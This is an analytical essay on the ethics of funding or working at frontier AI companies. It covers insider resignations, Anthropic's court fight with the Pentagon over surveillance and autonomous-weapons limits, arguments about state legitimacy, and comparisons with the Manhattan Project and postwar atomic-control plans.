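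An overall grade can also hide the fault that someone cares about most. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, their top company, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the strike killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that even using it in such a strike would not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. As with the Gulf money, how much this matters depends on why someone prefers Anthropic.

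Insiders know things that no rating covers, but they also have interests. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report of his posts, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but were racing because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. He still owned OpenAI equity then, so he stood to gain from the success of a company he was criticising. In November, Zvi reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

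Coxon's testimony is useful for comparing two workplaces but weaker as evidence about the danger itself. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that he had provided no "receipts". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that others suspect talk of extinction is a way to raise valuations and invite regulation that would favour the incumbents. That suspicion does not fit Coxon well, since he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but it is harder to dismiss when the speaker still works there.

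### The foreign rival

In American debates, the reckless developer is often an authoritarian state, usually China. The argument for backing even a lax American company against it is mostly about what happens after one of them wins. An authoritarian government with lasting control of transformative AI could monitor everyone and would no longer need to fear a revolt. A lax company in a democracy might cause an accident, but it still faces courts, a free press and elections. Even if the two were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, many people would much prefer that the company won.

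The AI Safety Index gives little support to the claim that Chinese developers are more reckless than others. The three companies that failed came from the United States, China and Europe, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, ranked above xAI. The reviewers attributed the two Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than company leadership, but the regulation still affects what the companies do.

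If developers in the two countries are equally dangerous, someone mainly worried about extinction has no reason to be persuaded by the argument.

The argument is also a poor guide to choosing between American developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were both ahead of the best Chinese models in mid-2026, so supporting whichever company is more careful would hold back China just as well. If a lax American company grows mainly at the expense of a careful American one, that does little to hold back China. And if the lax company protects its models badly, Chinese spies could steal them, and with them the lead its supporters helped build.

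Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia of China", and of OpenAI, helped to justify pushing ahead, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. But in his resignation posts he also said that the world was not on track to prevent an international race, and that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models.

The heads of the leading American companies endorsed slower development in September 2026. *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, in International Business Times Australia, points out that it is unclear how firmly they would support this if a pause seemed to help a Chinese developer. Nobody has tested whether China would slow down too, and in Tan's model the pressure to race comes from assuming that a rival won't.

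### Staying and leaving

Employees have discussed complicity in public more than most investors or customers have. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that transformative AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence today is that someone else may do it anyway.

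He joined Anthropic because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere. He also thinks the company does more good than harm, since he feels worse about an imagined world without it, though he adds that this comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead. But he doesn't think that settles whether to work there. Employees by default strengthen whatever their company is doing, so work at a harmful company is usually harmful, but a particular job may reduce the harm.

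Carlsmith acknowledges that his joining Anthropic could lead people to trust the company more than they should, so he published his disagreements with it. Because equity could make him reluctant to harm the company's business, he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He also arranged to write freely about most AI topics without the company's approval. A reader objected that the essay reads like a full case against taking the job, and that Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith answered that a pause would do little good without safety research during it, and that developers are well placed to show the world evidence of danger.

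Other employees share Coxon's fears but stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and he admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said he considered the risk from present models low, NDTV reports. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, Hubinger can't plead ignorance, so he has to defend staying by arguing that his own work lowers the risk.

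Those who leave give different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2026). He now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, complained of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he left because he expected the pressure to lead to that.

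The kind of work an employee does probably matters more than these reasons suggest. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. That work mainly improved his employer's chance of winning, whereas a safety researcher's work mainly reduces the harm if the employer wins. So two people with the same opinion of Anthropic could both be right, even if one leaves and the other stays.

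On the invented numbers, safety researchers might do more good at the reckless developer. Cutting its risk by one point lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points, while the same cut at the careful developer lowers it by only 0.1, because the careful developer seldom wins. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already has too much of the field's safety talent, though he still chose to work there. But a reckless developer may hire safety researchers for their reputations and ignore their findings, in which case the researchers would only help it win.

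## Whether a company or an elected government has the right to decide

Choosing which developer to fund or work for mostly depends on predicting how each would behave. Deciding who should control transformative AI also involves legitimacy, which is the right, not just the power, to make decisions that bind others. A doctor who knows what is wrong with a patient still may not operate without consent. A town council usually has the right to approve a road even if the road is badly planned. Similarly, a well-meaning company may have no right to decide for everyone else, and an elected government may have that right and use it badly.

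Some philosophers trace legitimacy to the consent of the people who have to obey, and others to a procedure that gives those people an equal say. A developer has little legitimacy on either view, because hardly anyone outside it has agreed to its decisions or voted on them. Joseph Raz's account is more favourable to a developer. He thought, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following its instructions than by acting on their own judgement. A developer's engineers may well know more than any official about how their model fails, but they have no special knowledge of how closely a government should be able to watch its citizens.

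### From a contract to two court rulings

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved both kinds of judgement. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its target without a human.

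That autumn the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explained the concern about surveillance in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). A weather app can sell its users' locations, and agencies can legally buy such data and combine it with other records. Agencies have lacked the analysts to do this for more than a small number of people, but AI could do it for everyone.

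On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That night, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

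Hegseth made the label official on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law before her, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models the Pentagon was already running. Its remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it so publicly. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

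On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, even if the company has "noble intentions". They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

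Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law required the same malicious intent as Section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

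The two rulings can both stand. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because she was applying a different law. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s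 Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development. But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the administration-friendly outlet RedState, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

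### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued within days of the ban that Anthropic had to give way. His reasoning in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may become as important to the balance of power as nuclear weapons.
2. A company that controlled it would then have a power base that could rival the American military.
3. No state will tolerate an independent power of that kind.
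4. So Anthropic must leave the final say over its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson takes the nuclear comparison from Amodei, who said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Thompson also points out that voters elect the president and Congress, while Amodei doesn't answer to the public. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, had put more weight on this point. Someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and Luckey thinks it should be people whom voters can remove. Thompson agrees but keeps the point separate from his own argument, which he calls "much more basic and brutal" and says has nothing to do with believing in American democracy.

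So the four steps mainly describe how states behave. The description may be accurate, and a prudent company would take it into account, but it doesn't give the state a right to behave that way. The Chinese government would have the same reason to crush a developer that refused to help it watch dissidents. The four steps can show that Anthropic will lose if it resists, but Thompson still needs the democratic argument to show that it ought to yield.

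If he is right about states, the case for racing is weaker, because the state would take control from whichever developer won. The government's character would then matter more than the winner's. A developer that had cut its safety work to get there first would have given up its scruples for control it couldn't keep. A careful winner would still be less likely to cause an accident along the way, which is a reason to want the careful developer to stay careful.

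Thompson's first two steps are about the future, and he admits that present models don't rival the military. According to evidence in Lin's ruling, which the government didn't rebut, Anthropic couldn't view, change or switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was running. In February, its independent power was limited to a clause in a contract. Thompson could reply that a state that waits until a company is strong enough to resist has waited too long. That is a good reason for Congress to write rules early, but it does less to justify threatening to destroy a company over a contract clause.

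States also tolerate more private power than the third step suggests. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine hoped to attack the Russian fleet. The United States was arming Ukraine, but it didn't seize Starlink, and the Pentagon signed a contract for the service the following year. Starlink doesn't rival the American military, so Thompson could accept this case without changing his mind about superintelligence.

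### The monopoly on force

Noah Smith, an economics writer who calls Amodei a personal friend, sides with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because it can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. He says this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs.

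Smith thinks that if frontier AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, a company that demands full control over it is in effect demanding a private nuclear weapon. In his view, if Anthropic reached superintelligence first and could still direct it, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies reached it, their leaders would be warlords. He believes that developers must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it, and he recommends submitting.

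His argument has more to do with legitimacy than Thompson's does, because it gives citizens a reason to want the state to prevail. People are generally safer where private armies can't fight one another. But a state can have a monopoly on force without every supplier agreeing to sell to it. Weber, who made the idea famous, defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory, which means the state decides who may use violence but needn't make the weapons. A private company can build fighter jets without threatening that monopoly, as long as it doesn't choose their targets, and a company that declines to build them is even less of a threat.

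Smith's reasoning therefore counts against a developer that uses AI to coerce people, or that reserves for its own use a model powerful enough to do so. It applies much less to a developer that won't let a customer use its model for surveillance.

According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit's majority worried that Claude's training could constrain a military operation even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. If soldiers come to depend on a model, whoever decided what it would refuse has some influence over how they fight. The same concern applies to OpenAI. Ball understood its agreement with the Pentagon to rely on technical safeguards instead of contractual limits, so that its system might recognise and refuse a request for domestic mass surveillance. On the majority's reading of the 2018 law, those safeguards look like manipulation at least as clearly as Anthropic's terms do.

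The second half of Smith's essay fits his argument better than the Pentagon's demands did. He fears that an angry teenager could soon tell an AI agent to design a lethal virus and have a laboratory make it, and he notes that there is no licensing or central monitoring to prevent this. States usually keep dangerous weapons out of private hands through general rules like these, which apply to every owner. Anthropic could obey such rules and keep both of its limits, whereas dropping the limits would not stop the teenager.

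### Cancelling a contract and punishing a company

In a post that Smith quotes, Ball concedes that it doesn't sound right for private companies to limit the military's use of technology, and says that Anthropic's limits felt more like policy than engineering. But he thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and said publicly that such terms were unacceptable. In his view, it attacked private property by also threatening the rest of Anthropic's business, which told every company to deal on the government's terms or face ruin. He joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

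Lin relied on much the same distinction in March. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Her order left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers (Lin, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's critics accept this too. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) faulted Lin's August decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, but granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Even Thompson wrote that one could see the Pentagon replacing Claude as a proper end to the standoff. So people on both sides agree that Anthropic and the Pentagon could each refuse to do business with the other, but they disagree about what else the government may do.

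Refusing to buy is harder to distinguish from punishing when the buyer is as large as the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit upheld only a ban on Claude in the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is close to what any customer might insist on. Ball thinks even that kind of ban could do lasting damage. He wonders whether Microsoft would have become the company it is if the Pentagon had barred contractors from using Windows on Pentagon work in the early 1990s. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its record stock market debut suggests that the ban did not cripple it, but Lin had blocked the widest version within a month.

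The government's behaviour suggests that it wanted to punish Anthropic. Three days before the ban, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to have done either. Katsas and Rao relied on a different fear, that Claude might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. This is more plausible, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by replacing Claude, without cutting Anthropic off from every company that supplies the military.

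That threat matters more to the race than the lost contract does. A developer of Anthropic's size can survive losing one customer over a scruple, but it probably couldn't survive losing Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts and supply its computing power. If a government punishes refusal in this way, it makes acting on any scruple it dislikes riskier and gives an advantage to developers with fewer scruples.

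### A president's order and a law

Thompson asks what should determine the permitted uses of AI if not laws passed by an elected Congress, but no law required Anthropic to sell Claude for surveillance. The demand came from the executive. Congress had limited the Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers under Section 3252, which requires it, for instance, to decide first that no less intrusive measure would do. Lin found that Hegseth had broken that law. Winning an election gives a president the right to use the powers the law grants, but it doesn't make an order that exceeds those powers democratic.

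The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves a similar gap. Ball says the administration's position is that it decides what is lawful until a court stops it, but a court may never hear of a classified programme. Much of what worried Amodei is also legal only because Congress wrote the rules before anyone could analyse a whole population's data at once. A use can therefore be legal even if elected representatives never considered and approved it.

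Thompson agrees that AI surveillance calls for new laws and stronger oversight, but he objects to an unelected executive setting the limits in the meantime. Until Congress acts, though, someone has to set them. If every developer agrees to the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon decides for itself, and if they all refuse, the surveillance is delayed. Congress can later correct an excessive refusal by authorising the use, but people can't regain privacy they have already lost. This is a reason to prefer refusal on surveillance, though not on everything, because an army that goes without a useful weapon may lose soldiers before Congress acts.

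The government has a better claim if the D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law correctly, because in that case Congress had given Hegseth the authority he used. Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks. Still, that law authorised the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but didn't oblige the supplier to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### The right to refuse

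A company that declines to sell something binds only itself, so it needs little legitimacy to do so. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, could turn down the weapons job without claiming any right to close the laboratory. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, but Anthropic had no veto if, as he had told Amodei three days earlier, the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

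It came closer to one than Hegseth implied, since Ball says Claude was then the only large language model available on classified systems. If a developer had the kind of lead that Cotra fears, no other supplier could replace it, and its refusal might determine what the state could do. The right to refuse is therefore weakest in the situation the race is meant to produce. A state facing a real emergency and a single possible supplier has some claim to compel it, preferably under a law that courts can review. Even then, many countries that conscript soldiers excuse conscientious objectors, and the company's engineers could resign.

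Commanders can plan around a fixed rule more easily than around a supplier's discretion. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant to be helpful, but company executives would then have been deciding on particular missions. That is much harder to defend than a general limit that both sides agreed to in advance. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever tried to restrict uses case by case, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

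On Raz's account of authority, Anthropic also had a stronger claim on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that its product can't yet be trusted to select human targets, and it should drop the objection once the product can. Anthropic had some technical worries about surveillance too, such as Claude collecting more information about Americans than its users intended. But its objection to surveillance depended mostly on a view about what democracies should do, and Amodei has no more authority on that than any other citizen. Like them, he can refuse to help, but he can't decide the matter for the country.

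### Governments that break the law

The democratic argument for the Pentagon assumes that voters can hold it to account, which is difficult if they don't know what it is doing. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that Congress had not authorised it.

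Thompson himself mentions Snowden's revelations and writes that one might have hoped the telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a company should leave such decisions to elected officials. If the telephone companies would have been right to refuse, private refusal is sometimes a useful check on an elected government, especially when secrecy keeps other checks from working.

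Lin's ruling that the government had broken the law in its treatment of Anthropic is a more recent example. But she had also blocked the ban within a month, and no court could stop a company with lasting control of superintelligence in the same way. Government lawbreaking is a good reason to limit what governments can do with AI, but a poor one for letting a company hold power without limits.

### Building without permission

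Anthropic needed little legitimacy to refuse the Pentagon, but it and its competitors need a great deal to build superintelligence, because doing so puts everyone at risk, including people who have never used their products. A developer's expertise may help it estimate that risk, but doesn't give it the right to consent for other people.

Altman said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project. That would give elected officials a decision that executives now make, but it would also put the project under an administration that had just tried to stop suppliers from doing business with Altman's main rival. More than nine in ten people live outside the United States, and they would have no more vote on an American government's project than on Altman's.

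In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A poll can't give anyone the right to decide, but this one makes it harder for developers or officials to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to leave the decision to them. Opinions may have changed since the dispute with the Pentagon.

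## How the case compares with state control of atomic energy

Altman suggested that AGI might be better as a government project, which is how the United States developed the atomic bomb. The government paid for the bomb during the Second World War and owned the plants that made it, and in 1946 Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly. Americans at the time disagreed about how long their lead would last, which part of the state should be in charge, and whether inspectors could catch a country that cheated. Some of the physicists had joined the project because they feared someone worse might build the bomb first, which is much the same reason that OpenAI's founders later gave.

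### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool in 1939. In a passage from his 1985 memoir, reproduced in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he describes how he talked himself into working on a bomb. He decided that the only way to stop Germany from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany.

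Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Allies designed the bomb, in early 1944. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that in March the project's head, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day. The American work was going so slowly that Rotblat doubted the Germans could be ahead. He explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed on unhappily in case they found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its project long before, and he resigned.

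John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of his colleagues too, so Rotblat wondered why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

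Several of the scientists who worked on the bomb out of curiosity planned to join the debate about its use once they had tested it. The United States tested it on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. An AI researcher who plans to speak up only once a dangerous system exists may have even less time.

Rotblat could say exactly what would make him leave, and he left when it happened. A developer would find that harder, because its reason for racing doesn't depend on a single rival. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, then about one another. Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI, and both companies now point to China. If one careless competitor dropped out, a developer could cite another, so a developer that never names its condition for leaving could keep racing indefinitely and still feel justified.

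The Allies also spent more than two years racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany after Germany had more or less stopped trying. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because scientists in Germany had discovered fission and nobody outside the country could see what they were doing with it. But the fear was mistaken, and by the time the Allies found out, their project had other purposes.

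Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did almost nothing to slow the bomb. Security officers there had a file accusing him of spying, and even after he refuted it they forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His departure therefore couldn't have the side effects that Glover hoped for when a scientist refuses weapons work, whereas Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did start an argument.

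### The Franck Report

Some of the scientists who stayed tried to influence the government from inside. In June 1945, seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the secretary of war a secret memorandum predicting a nuclear arms race. The memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic facts, or by monopolizing the world's uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science, had also put the lead at three or four years at most. The Soviet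 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

They also doubted that being ahead would make the country safe. A richer nation could build more and better bombs, but a smaller stockpile could still destroy its cities, and an enemy that feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, the only protection they could think of was to scatter American industry and the population of the big cities across the country.

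They therefore opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. If an agreement was possible, they argued, the United States should first show the weapon to other countries in a desert or on a barren island, to keep their trust. If an agreement was impossible, it should delay even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that "the thing does work". The government neither held a demonstration first nor delayed revealing the weapon.

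This second piece of advice is hard for AI companies to follow. ChatGPT's release showed every competitor and government that the technology worked. Anthropic had held back its own model, but a company that funds its research through sales can't do that for long. The army could have kept quiet because it had no customers.

The history also counts against the first premise of the argument for racing, that whoever builds transformative AI first gains lasting control. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and still couldn't stop the much poorer Soviet Union from catching up, whereas the leading AI developer is now only weeks ahead. But AI might be able to design better AI and look for rivals' laboratories, which an atomic bomb can't do. Someone who expects this can accept the history and still think that an AI lead would last.

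### Soldiers, civilians and the monopoly

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to hold these posts, and set long prison sentences for security breaches. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, supported the bill at first, but many younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it because they feared that the army would run their research permanently.

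Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945 that proposed five full-time civilian commissioners. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the supporters of secrecy, and the Senate amended the bill to give the military a formal liaison committee. President Truman signed the compromise, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and almost every plant that could make it in large amounts. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about weapons and fissile material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whoever they worked for. James Newman, who helped draft the law, called the result an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy.

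Companies still did much of the work. DuPont had built the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over running it. But neither could decide how much plutonium to make or sell any to a foreign customer. The state held all four powers over a developer and hired the companies' engineers.

The dispute of 1945 was about which part of the government should control atomic energy. The same question arises when people propose that "the government" should control AI, because the Pentagon, a civilian regulator and Congress would want different things from a frontier developer. The executive order of June 2026 already gave a central role to the Pentagon's National Security Agency.

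Civilian control did not bring much restraint, however. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954. When the Atomic Energy Commission began testing in Nevada in 1951, it assured people living nearby that they were in no danger, and Congress later compensated many of those who had lived downwind. The commission had no shareholders, but it still took less care than it should have because it was racing the Soviet Union. Taking AI away from companies would similarly remove the commercial pressure to cut corners, but a government competing with a rival country would still have a reason to cut them.

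The secrecy also backfired with an ally. Britain had helped to build the bomb, but the act stopped the United States from sharing what it knew, so Britain worked alone and tested its own bomb in 1952.

By 1954 Congress wanted private money for nuclear power, and a new Atomic Energy Act allowed companies to own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. Weapons remained a government monopoly, and the government owned the reactor fuel until 1964. The commission now had to promote the nuclear industry as well as regulate its safety. Congress ended that conflict only in 1974, when it abolished the commission and created a separate regulator. When companies began to own reactors, the state already held everything dangerous in the industry. A state that wants to license AI has to start from the opposite position, because companies already hold nearly all of the technology.

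### Why inspection was not enough

A state monopoly at home could not stop other countries from building bombs. In January 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee asked five consultants to design a system of international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

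The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report first considered a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors. Its five consultants all concluded that this would fail. Producing atomic power requires much of the same work as producing a bomb. If countries could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to establish how they intended to use what they produced.

Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. One type of uranium plant might need 300 of them, checking the staff as well as the meters. They would also need to keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Few good scientists would take such work, because it offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and they couldn't recognise a kind of factory they had never heard of.

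Barnard and colleagues thought that rivalry would do the most damage. Each country would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too, a problem that better instruments could not solve.

### How common ownership would remove the reason to race

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries altogether. The plan worked roughly as follows:

1. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, and would do all the mining and refining.
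2. It would also run every plant that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and do all research on atomic explosives.
3. Countries and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as medical research and some power generation, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb.
4. The Authority would spread its mines, plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none of them held a dangerous share.
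5. All this would come into force in stages, starting with a survey of raw materials.

The first two steps would make cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who found a uranium mine that didn't belong to the Authority would no longer have to establish its purpose, because the mine itself would be a violation. The Authority's geologists and engineers would be the most likely to notice a violation, since they would know the field better than anyone trying to deceive them.

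The fourth step dealt with the risk that a government would seize the plants on its territory. The Authority could not defend the plants against that government, but other governments could seize the plants on their own territory, so the first would gain little. A country would have less to fear from staying out of the race because no rival could lawfully get ahead, an unlawful attempt should be visible early, and a sudden seizure would not leave other countries helpless.

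The plan would have made an arms race less likely, but it had a serious weakness. If it broke down, every country with one of the Authority's plants would be much closer to a bomb than before, so a race would be quicker. Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch but might do it within twelve months of seizing a plant.

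Denaturing was also less reliable than many people thought. So many people asked about it that Groves convened a group of the project's scientists to assess how much safety it offered, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Baruch thought the public had overestimated it. In 1962, American designers successfully tested a bomb made of plutonium of the grade that power reactors produce. The consultants had at least allowed for such mistakes. They expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

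### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority and its control of raw materials but was vaguer about ownership, speaking of "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities. His main addition was punishment. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant, and none of the five great powers could use its United Nations veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

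Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto in a body where the United States had most of the votes, but it is doubtful how much this would have improved enforcement. The only punishment likely to stop a great power from building bombs was war, and no voting rule could make that safe. Terms proposed later in 1946 amounted more or less to an admission of this. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports that, under those terms, a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence.

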